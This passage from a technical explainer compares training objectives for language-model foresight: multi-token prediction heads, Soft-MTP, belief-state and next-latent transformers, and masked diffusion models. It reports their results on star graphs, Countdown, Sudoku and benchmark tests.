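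In one of their four tasks, a hidden graph has five parents with 500 children each. The model sees triples of two children followed by their shared parent, and has to produce new ones. The natural method is to choose a parent and then two of its children, which requires learning only the 2,500 links between children and parents. But a next-token model predicts the parent after seeing both children, when the parent is easy to identify, so it has little reason to choose one in advance. It therefore has to learn which second child can follow each first child, which means learning about 1.25 million pairs.

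In the second task, the model has to produce triangles from a hidden graph. In the other two, it has to write a scrambled list of edges that forms a circle or a line when rearranged. No reordering of the tokens would make these three tasks easy, because every token depends on the others. On all four tasks, the score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

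Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a mixture of teacherless and next-token training. It scored nearly five times as high on the sibling and triangle tasks as it did with next-token training alone, even though the researchers used a learning rate that favoured next-token training. Both versions generated one token at a time. In a transformer with 86 million parameters, teacherless training helped much less or not at all, while a diffusion model of similar size scored up to five times as high as the transformer did with next-token training.

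When the researchers put the parent before the children, next-token training improved but still fell far short of the teacherless model trained on the original order, so failure to plan the parent was probably only part of the problem. Some of the benefit of teacherless training seems to come from reduced memorisation, because the next-token model's most common fault was repeating its training data.

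That reduction did not come from a lack of capacity. The researchers put a random string in front of each training example and used new strings to get new outputs. When given the original strings, the teacherless model reproduced its training examples perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues expect its advantage to shrink with more data, so the result is evidence that the objective lets a model learn from fewer examples, much as with the star graphs that next-token models eventually solved.

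### Splitting the extra gradient in two

Teoh starts from a simple identity. Suppose an extra head predicts some future token. Let p be its probabilities for that token, and let x be the true token, written as a list with a 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others. A few positions later, the model's ordinary head predicts the same token after reading everything before it. Call those probabilities q. If both heads use the same output matrix W, the gradient of the log loss at the extra head's internal state is

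Wᵀ(p − x) = Wᵀ(p − q) + Wᵀ(q − x).

The derivation only adds and subtracts q, so it holds exactly for both parallel heads and sequential modules. The first part is the gradient from training the extra head to match q, with q held fixed. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own predictions. The second part, the residual, equals the gradient that the ordinary loss produces at the later position, but it acts on the earlier one.

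The two parts can differ, as these invented figures for "She moved to San Francisco in June" show. Each row concerns the true token's output score, and a negative number means training raises that score.

| True token | Extra head (p) | Later ordinary head (q) | Whole gradient (p − 1) | Self-distillation (p − q) | Residual (q − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
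| June | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.95 | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The model can easily predict "Francisco" once it has read "San", so most of the gradient pulls the extra head towards that later prediction. "June" is hard to predict even from the word before it, so most of the gradient is residual. Some of this residual comes from errors in q, which the model could learn to correct. The rest comes from chance, because the author could just as easily have moved in May. This random variation averages out over many examples, but it makes each update noisier and, unlike the model's errors, does not shrink as the model improves.

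Teoh measured both parts in models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The residual made up about 80 per cent of the extra gradient that reached the trunk. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 4.1 times lower than the self-distillation part's in the smallest model and 4.6 times lower in the largest. Moving the trunk's state one step along the self-distillation part lowered the next-token loss, while a step along the residual raised it. That test covers only a single step from a frozen model, so the effect on training had to be measured separately.

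### Training without the residual

Teoh's method, Soft-MTP, removes the residual from the gradient that reaches the extra modules and the trunk, but the output matrix still trains on the true tokens. The models used DeepSeek's sequential design with three extra modules and trained on 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text. The extra losses together had the same weight as the next-token loss.

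The table gives perplexity on held-out text of the same kind, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Perplexity, next-token | Perplexity, standard multi-token | Perplexity, Soft-MTP | Accuracy, next-token | Accuracy, standard multi-token | Accuracy, Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 | 47.42 | 46.84 | 46.91 |
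| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 | 50.79 | 50.38 | 50.46 |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 | 54.79 | 54.47 | 55.01 |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |

Standard multi-token training made next-token prediction worse at every model size. Removing the residual reversed about 4 per cent of this worsening in the smallest model and nearly half of it in the largest. Even then, plain next-token training had the lowest perplexity on this text. Soft-MTP had the highest average accuracy at the two larger sizes, by about half a point or less.

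After discarding the extra modules, Teoh also fine-tuned the 1.2-billion-parameter models on mathematics and code with the next-token loss alone. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, next-token pretraining scored 47.7 per cent, standard multi-token training 48.6 and Soft-MTP 49.7. On HumanEval, with 64 attempts per problem, the scores were 39.0, 40.9 and 43.9 respectively. On the harder MATH-500 test, standard multi-token training scored 23.2 per cent, below the 24.8 for next-token pretraining, while Soft-MTP scored 25.0.

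A variant that also trained the output matrix towards q did even better on mathematics, scoring 50.3 per cent on GSM8K and 26.0 per cent on MATH-500. Its extra loss never used the true future tokens, so the benefit cannot have come from extra information about the text.

At 689 million parameters and above, Soft-MTP predicted the true future tokens better than standard training did, even though only the shared output matrix learned from them directly. It also drafted slightly better, with 1.8 to 2.2 per cent more tokens accepted per check. A developer who only wants faster drafting can train a separate drafter after pretraining. According to Teoh, DeepSeek did this for V4.1-Flash and dropped multi-token prediction from that model's pretraining.

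### Why copying can lengthen the horizon

Even given Teoh's results, the extra heads could teach the trunk something new, because q comes from a position where the model has read more of the text. After "She moved to", a parallel head can best match the later prediction by averaging it over both cities. If q is accurate, this average is also the best answer under the standard loss, so the trunk's state at "to" needs just as much information about the future under either objective.

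The star graph is a clearer example. At the 7, a parallel extra head has to predict the 2. One position later, the 5 is in the context and the ordinary head can copy the 2, so q is almost equal to x, the residual almost disappears, and nearly all of the extra gradient is self-distillation. But at the 7, the 5 is not yet in the context, and the only reliable way to match the later prediction is to work backward from the goal. The model has to learn to plan, because the later position supplies the answer but not a method that would work at the earlier one.

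By this reasoning, Huang and colleagues' success on star graphs is a case of self-distillation. The argument is weaker for Teoh's sequential design, because its module receives the 5 before predicting the 2 and could copy the answer too. Self-distillation also requires some position to have the answer. If the ordinary head can only guess among three branches, training an earlier head to match it will only reproduce the guess.

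*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this directly. A small head takes the model's internal state at one position and learns to predict the model's states at later positions, which are held fixed as targets. The head doesn't receive the tokens in between as input or the future tokens as labels. On Countdown problems with target numbers not seen in training, next-token training scored 46.4 per cent. Adding prediction of the model's own state eight positions ahead raised this to 56.7 per cent, and the best version with parallel token heads scored 58.9 per cent. Learning from its own later states therefore gave the model about four-fifths of the largest gain.

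Czinczoll and colleagues also checked after each equation whether the remaining numbers could still make the target. Models trained with their method, parallel heads or DeepSeek's modules all left the target reachable more often than the next-token model did. Better arithmetic alone would not give a model this advantage in choosing its first equation, so this is good evidence that the extra training affects present choices.

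For ordinary text, the same researchers trained models of about 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and used linear probes to predict future tokens from the last layer's state. The probes generally predicted better on multi-token models from the second token onwards, but worse for the next token. One version with parallel heads did best for tokens two to five places ahead, but did worse than next-token training from the twelfth token onwards. The training had covered only four tokens ahead, and its benefit was likewise limited to nearby tokens.

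These probes cannot show how much of the information is new. In a next-token model, information about later tokens is easiest to recover from the middle layers, and extra heads may only keep it available until the last layer, where they use it. Even in the middle layers, this information may not amount to a plan. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that features in Gemma 2 shaped mainly by losses at later positions contributed less to predictions of future tokens than features that serve the present prediction. It attributes most of the apparent lookahead to nearby tokens requiring similar features.

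There is also evidence that training a model to make the same prediction in earlier layers changes what its states contain. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares a small Llama model with a version fine-tuned to predict the next token from its early layers as well as its last. Probes for the next three tokens indicated that this fine-tuning made the intermediate states carry more information about later tokens, even though it only trained the model to predict the next one.

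### Where the foresight is new

The evidence that multi-token training teaches new foresight is strongest on star graphs, where next-token models did no better than chance on new graphs and so had no usable plan for an extra head to reveal. The large gain on 3-SAT also suggests new foresight, though possible overfitting makes this less certain. On Countdown, next-token models already solved about half of the problems, and the extra objective seems to have strengthened an ability they partly had. In the open-ended tasks, better planning and reduced memorisation both contributed, and the experiments do not fully separate their effects.

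On ordinary web text, multi-token training seems more to make the model's existing foresight explicit than to teach planning. The extra losses made later tokens easier to read from the last layer, but they did not improve next-token prediction on held-out text. The benefits after fine-tuning on mathematics and code are harder to classify, since they could come from something other than planning.

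All the puzzle results come from models trained on thousands or millions of examples of one task, whereas planning problems are rare in a pretraining corpus. Training Soft-MTP with parallel heads on star graphs would test the connection between the two lines of evidence. If the argument above is right, models trained without the residual should still learn to find the first node. If they fail, the true future tokens must provide something that the model's own later predictions do not.

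## What changes when a model must represent the whole future?

Extra prediction heads train a model's internal state to predict a few more tokens. Other researchers have set a more demanding target called a belief state, a single state containing everything in the past that matters for the rest of the text. The term comes from the study of decisions under incomplete information, where it means a summary of past observations so complete that going back to them would add nothing.

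### What a belief state is

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, give a formal definition. Suppose a model has read the tokens x₁, …, xₜ of a text that ends at x_T. A vector v is a belief state for what it has read if some random procedure g, given only v, can sample from

P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ).

The samples must have the right joint distribution, so the tokens have to fit together as they would in real text. The definition does not require v to be minimal, so v may also contain useless information about the past. The definition also does not limit how much computation g may do.

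An invented example shows why ordinary objectives do not guarantee such a state. Two more bits follow each of two histories, A and B. After A the bits are always equal, and after B they always differ.

| History | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | First bit is 1 | Second bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After either history, the best next-token prediction gives each value a probability of 0.5. A parallel head for the second bit should also predict 0.5, since it doesn't receive the first bit. Both objectives can therefore reach their lowest possible loss even if the model's state is identical after A and B. But that shared state doesn't contain enough information to sample the pair correctly. The best g could do is treat all four pairs as equally likely, which would produce an impossible pair half the time.

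A next-token transformer still generates the pair correctly. Once the first bit is in the context, the model can attend to A or B in the history to determine the second bit, so it doesn't need to encode the difference between them any earlier.

Hu and colleagues use essentially this example to prove that parallel heads do not guarantee a belief state. A simpler language, with two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB, shows the same for next-token training. The second letter is always C, so the state after the first letter need not record what that letter was. A second head would have to predict the last letter, so the state would have to record the first. Parallel heads therefore add information to the state, but not information about how future tokens depend on one another.

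### The Belief State Transformer

The Belief State Transformer has two encoders. A forward encoder F turns the beginning of a text into a state, and a backward encoder B does the same for the end of the text, reading from right to left. Two output heads receive both states. One predicts the token just after the beginning, and the other predicts the token just before the end. For a beginning x₁, …, xₜ and an end xₜ₊ₖ, …, x_T, the loss is

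−log pₙ(xₜ₊₁ | F, B) − log pₚ(xₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | F, B),

averaged over all ways to choose the two pieces. For example, given "She moved to" and "in June", the next-token head has to predict "San" and the previous-token head "Francisco". The end may also be empty, in which case the previous-token head has to predict the last token of the whole text.

The proof that F becomes a belief state uses the chain rule in reverse. The probability of the whole future is the probability of its last token given the beginning, times the probability of the second-to-last token given the beginning and the last token, and so on back to xₜ₊₁. A perfect previous-token head supplies each of these factors. One can therefore sample the last token, pass it to B, sample the token before it, and continue back to xₜ₊₁. F stays fixed throughout and is the only source of information about the beginning, so it must contain everything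 about the beginning that is relevant to the future.

In the two-bit example, the previous-token head must at some point predict the first bit given the second. The two bits are the same after A and opposite after B, so F has to differ between the two histories.

To generate text, the model uses the next-token head with an empty suffix. The encoding of the empty suffix never changes, so the model no longer needs the backward encoder and writes from left to right like a standard autoregressive model.

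### Star graphs and parity

Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on star graphs written G(d, l), which have d paths of l nodes each, including the centre. They generated 8 million examples of each of three shapes, G(2,5), G(5,5) and G(2,20), and used six-layer encoders. It learned all three shapes. A next-token transformer's accuracy never exceeded 1/d, and teacherless training succeeded only on G(2,5), although each alternative received at least as much computation as the Belief State Transformer.

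Two changes to the data also failed. One named a node partway along the path as the goal, and the other moved a later piece of the path in front of the answer. Frydenlund later got a similar change of goal to work on small graphs, but used up to 100 million fresh examples.

Removing either the previous-token head or the backward encoder returned accuracy to the level of random guessing among the paths. The earlier example, where the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8, suggests why. Given the graph and the end "8", the previous-token head has to predict 2, one step back from the goal. Given "2, 8", it has to predict 5. Each prediction needs only one lookup, and together they cover the whole path. They all rely on the same forward state, which the next-token head then uses to choose 5.

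Probes of the forward state are consistent with this explanation. On G(2,5), small probe networks could recover every later node of the path from the forward state at the start, but they could not recover all of these nodes from the next-token model's state. Nodes near the goal became recoverable early in training, and nodes near the centre later.

Hu and colleagues also show how to turn parity into a star-graph problem, which helps explain why next-token training gets stuck. Two paths leave the centre, one on the left and one on the right. For each bit of a string, the paths swap sides if the bit is 1 and stay where they are if it is 0. The goal is the last node on the right. With the string 101, the paths swap twice, so the path that reaches the goal started on the right. In general, that path starts on the right if the number of 1s is even and on the left if it is odd, so the first node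 on that path gives the parity.

Researchers conjecture that learning parity over long strings takes exponentially many examples. The argument applies once a model has learned the Clever Hans cheat. Previous-token prediction adds training signals that a model cannot satisfy by using the cheat.

### Stories, and the cost of two encoders

Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on natural language using TinyStories, a collection of 2.7 million simple synthetic stories. Their 80-million-parameter model had to write the middle of a story from its first 50 and last 100 tokens. They compared it with an 85-million-parameter transformer trained for the same task by placing the end of the story before the beginning. GPT-4 judged the results for 100 stories and chose the Belief State Transformer's version 64 per cent of the time (confidence interval 54 to 74 per cent).

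This is weak evidence for the value of belief states. The Belief State Transformer was given the ending, so its backward encoder was active during writing. Each model also used its own search method to choose among 120 candidates, and the Belief State Transformer's stories got worse when it used the other model's method. The comparison also lacked an ordinary next-token model of the same size.

The original design predicted the next token worse than a plain transformer (a loss of 1.013 compared with 0.929) and trained about 15 times more slowly. A revised version shares one set of parameters between the encoders, trains on 2 per cent of the possible pairs, and gives most of the weight in its training objective to ordinary next-token prediction. Its loss was 0.926, but it still trained almost four times more slowly than the plain transformer. Hu and colleagues describe their experiments as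 a proof of concept.

### Joint prediction of the next few tokens

An approach that takes less computation is to require the state to hold the joint distribution of only a few future tokens. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) adds a small attention module that must predict the next token from one trunk state and the true tokens that come after that state. In the two-bit example, the module receives the first bit and the state at the end of the history, and it can predict the second bit only if the state differs between A and B.

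The transformer layer in a DeepSeek module attends to earlier positions, so the module can retrieve A or B from them and the state does not have to encode it. Ahn and colleagues therefore block this attention, so that the module's only input from the earlier text is that one state.

They call the result a short-horizon belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* derives the condition under which it is a full belief state: the distribution of the tokens that the model predicts jointly must determine the distribution of everything after them. If ten identical filler tokens stood between the history and the two bits, a model that predicted four tokens jointly would have no reason to record A or B at the end of the history. The condition rarely holds for long documents, because they contain many details that matter only hundreds of tokens later.

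In star-graph experiments with about 11 million parameters, joint prediction solved G(2,5), G(2,10) and G(5,5), while parallel heads solved only G(2,5). Joint prediction had not reached full accuracy on G(7,7) after 20,000 training steps. Ahn and colleagues also trained a language model of 162 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Its next-token loss rose from 3.062 to 3.100 when it was trained to predict one extra token, and to 3.119 with four.

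### Predicting the next state

Next-latent prediction trains the model to predict its own next internal state. A small network takes the state hₜ and the true next token and predicts hₜ₊₁, the state the transformer computes one position later. Training treats hₜ₊₁ as a fixed target, which discourages the model from making prediction easy by making all its states alike. A further loss penalizes differences between the next-token probabilities produced from the predicted state and those produced from the real one.

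In the two-bit example, suppose the first bit is 0. The transformer attends to the history, and its state predicts 0 after A and 1 after B. The small network has to produce these two different states but receives the same bit in both cases, so its input states must already differ. In effect, attention retrieves the information when it is needed, and the extra loss trains the state one position earlier to hold it too.

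Repeating this step proves the general result. From hₜ one can sample a next token, compute the next state from hₜ and that token, sample again, and so on to the end of the text. If both kinds of prediction are perfect, hₜ is a belief state, even though the model is trained to predict only one state ahead.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* tests the method on several tasks. On Countdown, next-token training solved 33.1 per cent of problems and the Belief State Transformer 42.3 per cent. The other methods depended on how many steps beyond the next token they predicted in training:

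| Extra steps predicted | Parallel heads | Joint prediction | Next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 57.3 | 55.0 | 58.7 |

Next-latent prediction gets most of its benefit from a single step, presumably because each state passes information about later ones back to the state before it. With eight steps, parallel heads perform nearly as well. Matching the states contributed more than matching the token probabilities, giving 50.7 per cent on its own compared with 38.2 per cent.

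Next-latent prediction also solved star graphs nearly perfectly with only 200,000 training examples, including G(7,7), where the Belief State Transformer began to fail. The largest test used language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and excluded the Belief State Transformer because it required too much compute. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 58.82 per cent for next-token training, and 58.79 and 59.21 per cent for next-latent prediction with one and two steps. Perplexity on held-out text was slightly worse for next-latent prediction, at 10.83 and 10.88, compared with 10.52 for next-token training.

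Drafting provides better evidence about what the states contain. The small network can predict several states in a row from one real state and the tokens drafted so far, without using the earlier text. After training with two steps, the main model accepted an average of 4.59 of the small network's drafted tokens at a time on Wikipedia articles and 2.83 on code. A single state therefore held enough of the past to continue a text beyond the two steps used in training.

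### Summaries of the future

A summary can cover a longer stretch of future text than separate heads, but it loses some detail. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of summary. The simpler is a bag of words, in which an extra head predicts which tokens will occur in a window of up to 100 future tokens, but not where. The other is the state of a second language model, trained to read text from right to left, after it has read the future text. The main model learns to predict that state.

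On star graphs with two paths of eight nodes, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with parallel heads, even with four extra ones, but reached 100 per cent with the bag of words. However, a bag of words includes every token in the window, whether or not the preceding text helps predict it. In a second task, each text consisted of several unrelated groups of tokens, and the bag of words stopped helping when there were more than six groups. The learned summary sped up training at every number of groups tested, apparently because the reverse model focuses on tokens related to the one it is about to predict.

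Neither summary guarantees a belief state. Both begin with the token after next. In the two-bit example, that token is a coin flip after either history, so the best prediction of the summary can be the same for A and B.

Mahajan and colleagues trained much larger models than the belief-state papers did, with 3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens and 8 billion parameters on a trillion. These are the percentages for the larger size, with one extra head in each multi-token method and 16 attempts per problem in mathematics and code:

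| Test | Next-token | Parallel head | DeepSeek module | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

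The learned summary beat next-token training on five of the six tests, but the reverse model was as large as the main one and trained for as long, which roughly doubled the total computation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the method beats next-token training for the same total computation. At 3 billion parameters, the largest gain was on GSM8K, from 41.0 to 43.6 per cent, and the other scores moved by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

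LightMTP, from Czinczoll and colleagues, needs no second model. Its head predicts the main model's later states without being given the tokens in between, so it trains the model to anticipate an average over possible futures. Again, that average need not differ between A and B. The targets come from a layer two-thirds of the way up the trunk, and the method increases the number of parameters by at most 1 per cent.

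In models of about 1.4 billion parameters, its main version matched next-token training on held-out text and averaged 40.30 over 22 language tasks, compared with 40.43 for next-token training. Parallel heads and DeepSeek's modules did worse on both measures. The learned summaries averaged 40.25 on the language tasks, but their Countdown scores varied widely across three training runs, which ended at 39.2, 17.7 and 47.7 per cent.

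Czinczoll and colleagues also measured an anticipation cost, defined as the rise in next-token loss divided by the gain in how well probes can predict later tokens. The best version of LightMTP had an anticipation cost about a hundredth that of learned summaries or DeepSeek's modules. Adding a penalty that kept states at different positions from becoming alike made later tokens even easier for probes to predict, but worsened next-token prediction.

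### A longer horizon or a tidier store?

A belief state cannot contain more information about the future than the text it summarises, because the model computes it from that text. A next-token transformer can access the same information through attention. In the two-bit example, recording A or B at the end of the history does not improve the prediction of any single bit. It only puts the information in one place before the model uses it.

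In the star graph task, a vector listing every edge and the goal would be a belief state, because a powerful enough g could trace the path from it. A model could therefore satisfy the definition without planning. In practice, g is a small output head that probably cannot trace a long path, so training favours a state in which the path is already worked out. The proofs guarantee that the state contains the necessary information, but any lengthening of the planning horizon comes from the head's limits.

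On star graphs, the models went from guessing the first node to choosing it correctly, which shows that their horizon lengthened. It probably lengthened on Countdown too, but by less.

An experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan separates the two effects better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trained models of about 88 million parameters on 91 million random routes, written as lists of turns. All of them predicted legal next turns 100 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of routes, but they differed in other ways:

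| Training | Same continuation from the same place (%) | Effective dimensions of the state | Valid routes after forced detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 65 | 160.1 | 85.0 |
| Parallel heads | 64 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| Joint prediction | 32 | 215.8 | 87.0 |
| Next-latent prediction | 71 | 52.7 | 95.0 |

The first measure compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A model with a coherent internal map should continue both in the same way. The second estimates how many independent directions the states vary in. The third replaces the model's chosen turn with a random legal one three-quarters of the time.

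Next-latent prediction produced the most compact states, and the model recovered from detours more often than the next-token model did. Parallel heads, which are not guaranteed to produce a belief state, did equally well on detours and almost as well on compactness. Joint prediction is meant to produce at least a short-horizon belief state, but its states were the least consistent. The definition of a belief state allows this, because a state can hold everything relevant to the future and still keep irrelevant details of the route that led there.

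The evidence for a longer horizon is weaker in natural language. On TinyStories, probes of the last layer predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead more accurately after next-latent training than after next-token training, with no loss of accuracy on the next token. With parallel heads and joint prediction, the probes' accuracy fell sharply with distance. As with the earlier probes of the last layer, the next-token model might hold some of this information elsewhere. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also had slightly worse perplexity, which provides no evidence that it used new foresight to choose its words.

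So far, belief-state training seems to help models look further ahead on puzzles that require a plan. On ordinary text, it seems mostly to organize the information they store. Better organization may matter more in larger models or longer documents, but the objectives backed by a proof have had little testing there. The 8-billion-parameter models learned to predict summaries of future tokens, which can omit the dependencies between those tokens that a belief state must contain.

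## Do diffusion language models look further ahead?

The Belief State Transformer learns to predict a missing token from the beginning and the end of a text. Masked diffusion models train on a more general version of this task, in which any of the tokens may be missing and the model restores them from the rest. Diffusion means generating data by starting from noise and removing it in steps, as most image generators do. In masked diffusion, the noise consists of hidden tokens. Because a masked diffusion model can write the end of an answer before the beginning, some researchers expect it to plan better than a model that writes from left to right.

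### Training on hidden tokens

A training step for a masked diffusion model works like this:

1. Take a text from the data and choose a number t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask symbol with probability t.
3. Have the network predict the original token at every masked position, using all the visible tokens on both sides.
4. Add up the log losses on the masked tokens and divide by t.

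Suppose the text is "She moved to Paris in June", t is 0.5, and the masks happen to fall on "moved", "in" and "June". If the network gives these words probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1, the losses are 0.92, 0.22 and 2.30. They add up to 3.44, and dividing by t gives 6.88. The network predicts about nine times as many tokens at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1, and dividing by t cancels this difference so that heavily masked texts don't dominate the loss.

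The training loss is the average of this quantity over texts, values of t and choices of mask:

L = E[ (1/t) Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | x̃) ],

where x̃ is the partly masked text and the sum runs over the masked positions i. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, prove that L has a second meaning. Imagine restoring a fully masked text one token at a time in some order, and adding up the log losses along the way. L is the average of that total over all possible orders.

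The words of a six-word sentence can be predicted in 720 orders, one of which is left to right. A next-token model has to learn six predictions for this sentence, while a masked model has to learn 192, because each of the six words can be the target with any subset of the other five visible.

*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explains that L is an upper bound on the log loss of the whole text. If a model restores tokens in a random order, the probability that it produces a given text is the average of the probabilities under the separate orders, and the negative log of an average is never more than the average of the negative logs. If two orders give a text probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, the true loss is 5.29, while L, the average of the two losses, is 6.91. L equals the true loss when every order gives the text the same probability, as in a perfect model. The chain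 rule holds in any order, so masked diffusion and next-token training have the same ideal model. If diffusion models look further ahead, it must be because of what they learn in practice or how they generate text.

### Writing a sentence out of order

To generate text, a masked diffusion model starts from an answer that consists entirely of masks. In each pass the network predicts every masked position, and a sampler (the program that turns probabilities into text) keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions masked. If the prompt asks for a six-word sentence that ends in "June", generation might go like this:

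| Pass | Text after the pass |
|---|---|
| Start | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 1 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ June |
| 2 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ in June |
| 3 | She ▢ to ▢ in June |
| 4 | She moved to Paris in June |

A left-to-right model would have to prepare for "June" while generating the five words before it. The diffusion model fills in "June" on its first pass, so every later prediction can attend to it.

The sampler determines whether the model can also revise tokens it has already chosen. In the standard form of masked diffusion that Kim and colleagues describe, a token never changes once the sampler has kept it. Other models start from random words instead of masks, and can replace any word in any pass. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) illustrates this with a two-word text that starts as "blue moon", turns into "dark cloud" and ends as "red sunset".

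### Words chosen in the same pass can clash

The fourth pass in the example fills in two words at once. Suppose "She ▢ to ▢ in June" has only two completions, which are equally common: "She moved to Paris in June" and "She listened to Mozart in June". The network correctly gives "moved" and "listened" a probability of 0.5 each in the first gap, and does the same for "Paris" and "Mozart" in the second. But the sampler draws the two words independently, so half the time it produces "She moved to Mozart in June" or "She listened to Paris in June". Parallel prediction heads have the same weakness, which is how they produce "San Angeles".

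Filling in one word per pass avoids the problem, because once "moved" is in place, the next pass gives "Paris" a probability of 1. But a text of 256 tokens then takes 256 passes, and the model loses the speed that most developers want it for. Google DeepMind acknowledges that choosing tokens simultaneously sometimes produces inconsistent text, and its sampler limits how uncertain the tokens kept in one pass can be.

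Many recent models make a different compromise, called block diffusion. They divide the text into blocks, write the blocks from left to right, and use diffusion only within each block. Finished blocks don't change, so the model can store its internal states for them instead of recomputing them in every pass. The method also lets the length of a text vary. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) lists it among the basic components of today's open-source models. Within a block, the model can still write a later word before an earlier one. But when it writes the first block, nothing in the third exists yet, so across blocks it has the same limitation as a next-token model.

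### What the training objective teaches

Ye and colleagues tested planning on small graphs. Each graph contained the correct path and one distracting path, and at the fork the model had to choose the branch that led to the goal. The fork's position varied, so the model had to look between zero and five nodes ahead. The researchers trained next-token and diffusion models on 50,000 examples, using the same three-layer transformer with about 6 million parameters.

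The next-token model solved the problem only when it had to look ahead at most one node, and did little better than guessing beyond that. Ye and colleagues had made the task symmetrical, so reversing the answer, which works well on path-star graphs, only moved the difficulty to the other end. The diffusion model solved the problem at every distance. Next-token models with up to 1.5 billion parameters still failed on the same data, although a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion succeeded. More data also helped, but the amount next-token training needed grew exponentially with the distance.

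Random masks probably help because they supply the easier versions of the problem that Frydenlund found missing from the path-star task. For example, when a mask hides only the 5 in the path 7, 5, 2, 8, the model can find it with a single lookup. Teacherless training hides the whole answer every time, which amounts to diffusion with t fixed at 1. A model trained this way on 50,000 examples failed to fit the training data and produced paths that didn't exist in the graph, so partly visible answers seem to be important for learning the task.

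These results could still be due to the order in which the diffusion model generates tokens. To test this, Ye and colleagues measured its loss on the hardest token in a single pass, with all later tokens masked, so that it had exactly the same information as a next-token model. Its loss was still much lower than the next-token model's. Neither generation order nor extra passes can explain this difference, so it is the best evidence that the objective itself makes the model look further ahead, though it comes from one artificial task and a very small network.

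Ye and colleagues also reported large gains on harder puzzles. Their diffusion model solved 91.5 per cent of Countdown problems and all the Sudokus, while a next-token model solved 45.8 and 20.7 per cent. But for these tests they gave difficult tokens extra weight in training, and the sampler filled in the easiest positions first, so the results don't show how much the basic objective contributed.

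Learning all the orders has a drawback on ordinary text, because some masks pose problems much harder than any a next-token model faces. Kim and colleagues give the extreme case of a text that begins with random characters and continues with a cryptographic hash of them, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The text is easy to learn from left to right, but when the beginning is masked, the model would have to reverse the hash. They argue, partly from a conjecture in statistical physics, that less contrived data can also contain masking problems that no efficient algorithm can solve.

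Natural language shows a milder version of this. Kim and colleagues trained models to predict text in one fixed random order, and these models did worse than left-to-right models at every amount of computation tested. The disadvantage was smaller for orders closer to left to right. Even a masked model trained on all orders predicted text best from left to right, with a loss of 3.171, compared with 3.245 in random orders.

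Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, compared small models trained on the same 9 billion tokens of web text, and measured their perplexity on a mixture of benchmark questions:

| Model | Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Next-token prediction | 20.98 |
| Duo | Diffusion with random words as noise | 24.36 |
| MDLM | Masked diffusion | 28.45 |
| BD3-LM | Block diffusion | 36.16 |

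Researchers usually calculate a diffusion model's perplexity from the upper bound, so part of the difference may come from the bound rather than from worse predictions. Still, nothing here suggests that training on every order makes a model better at predicting ordinary text.

### What the filling order adds

Sudoku has no natural reading order. Some cells can be worked out from the digits already in the grid, while others depend on cells that are still empty, and the easy cells differ from puzzle to puzzle. To separate the effect of the order in which cells are filled from the effect of training, Kim and colleagues trained a masked model once and then changed only the sampler's rule for choosing the next cell.

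One rule picks the cell whose most likely digit has the highest probability. This can go wrong when two digits are almost equally likely. Suppose the network gives one cell a 4 with probability 0.50 and a 7 with probability 0.49, and gives another cell a 2 with probability 0.45 and every other digit less than 0.10. The rule would pick the first cell. A better rule picks the cell with the largest gap between its two most likely digits. The gap is 0.01 in the first cell and more than 0.35 in the second, so this rule would pick the second.

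These figures are percentages of puzzles solved. In a Zebra puzzle, the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. The harder Sudokus require trial and error or techniques that the training puzzles never needed.

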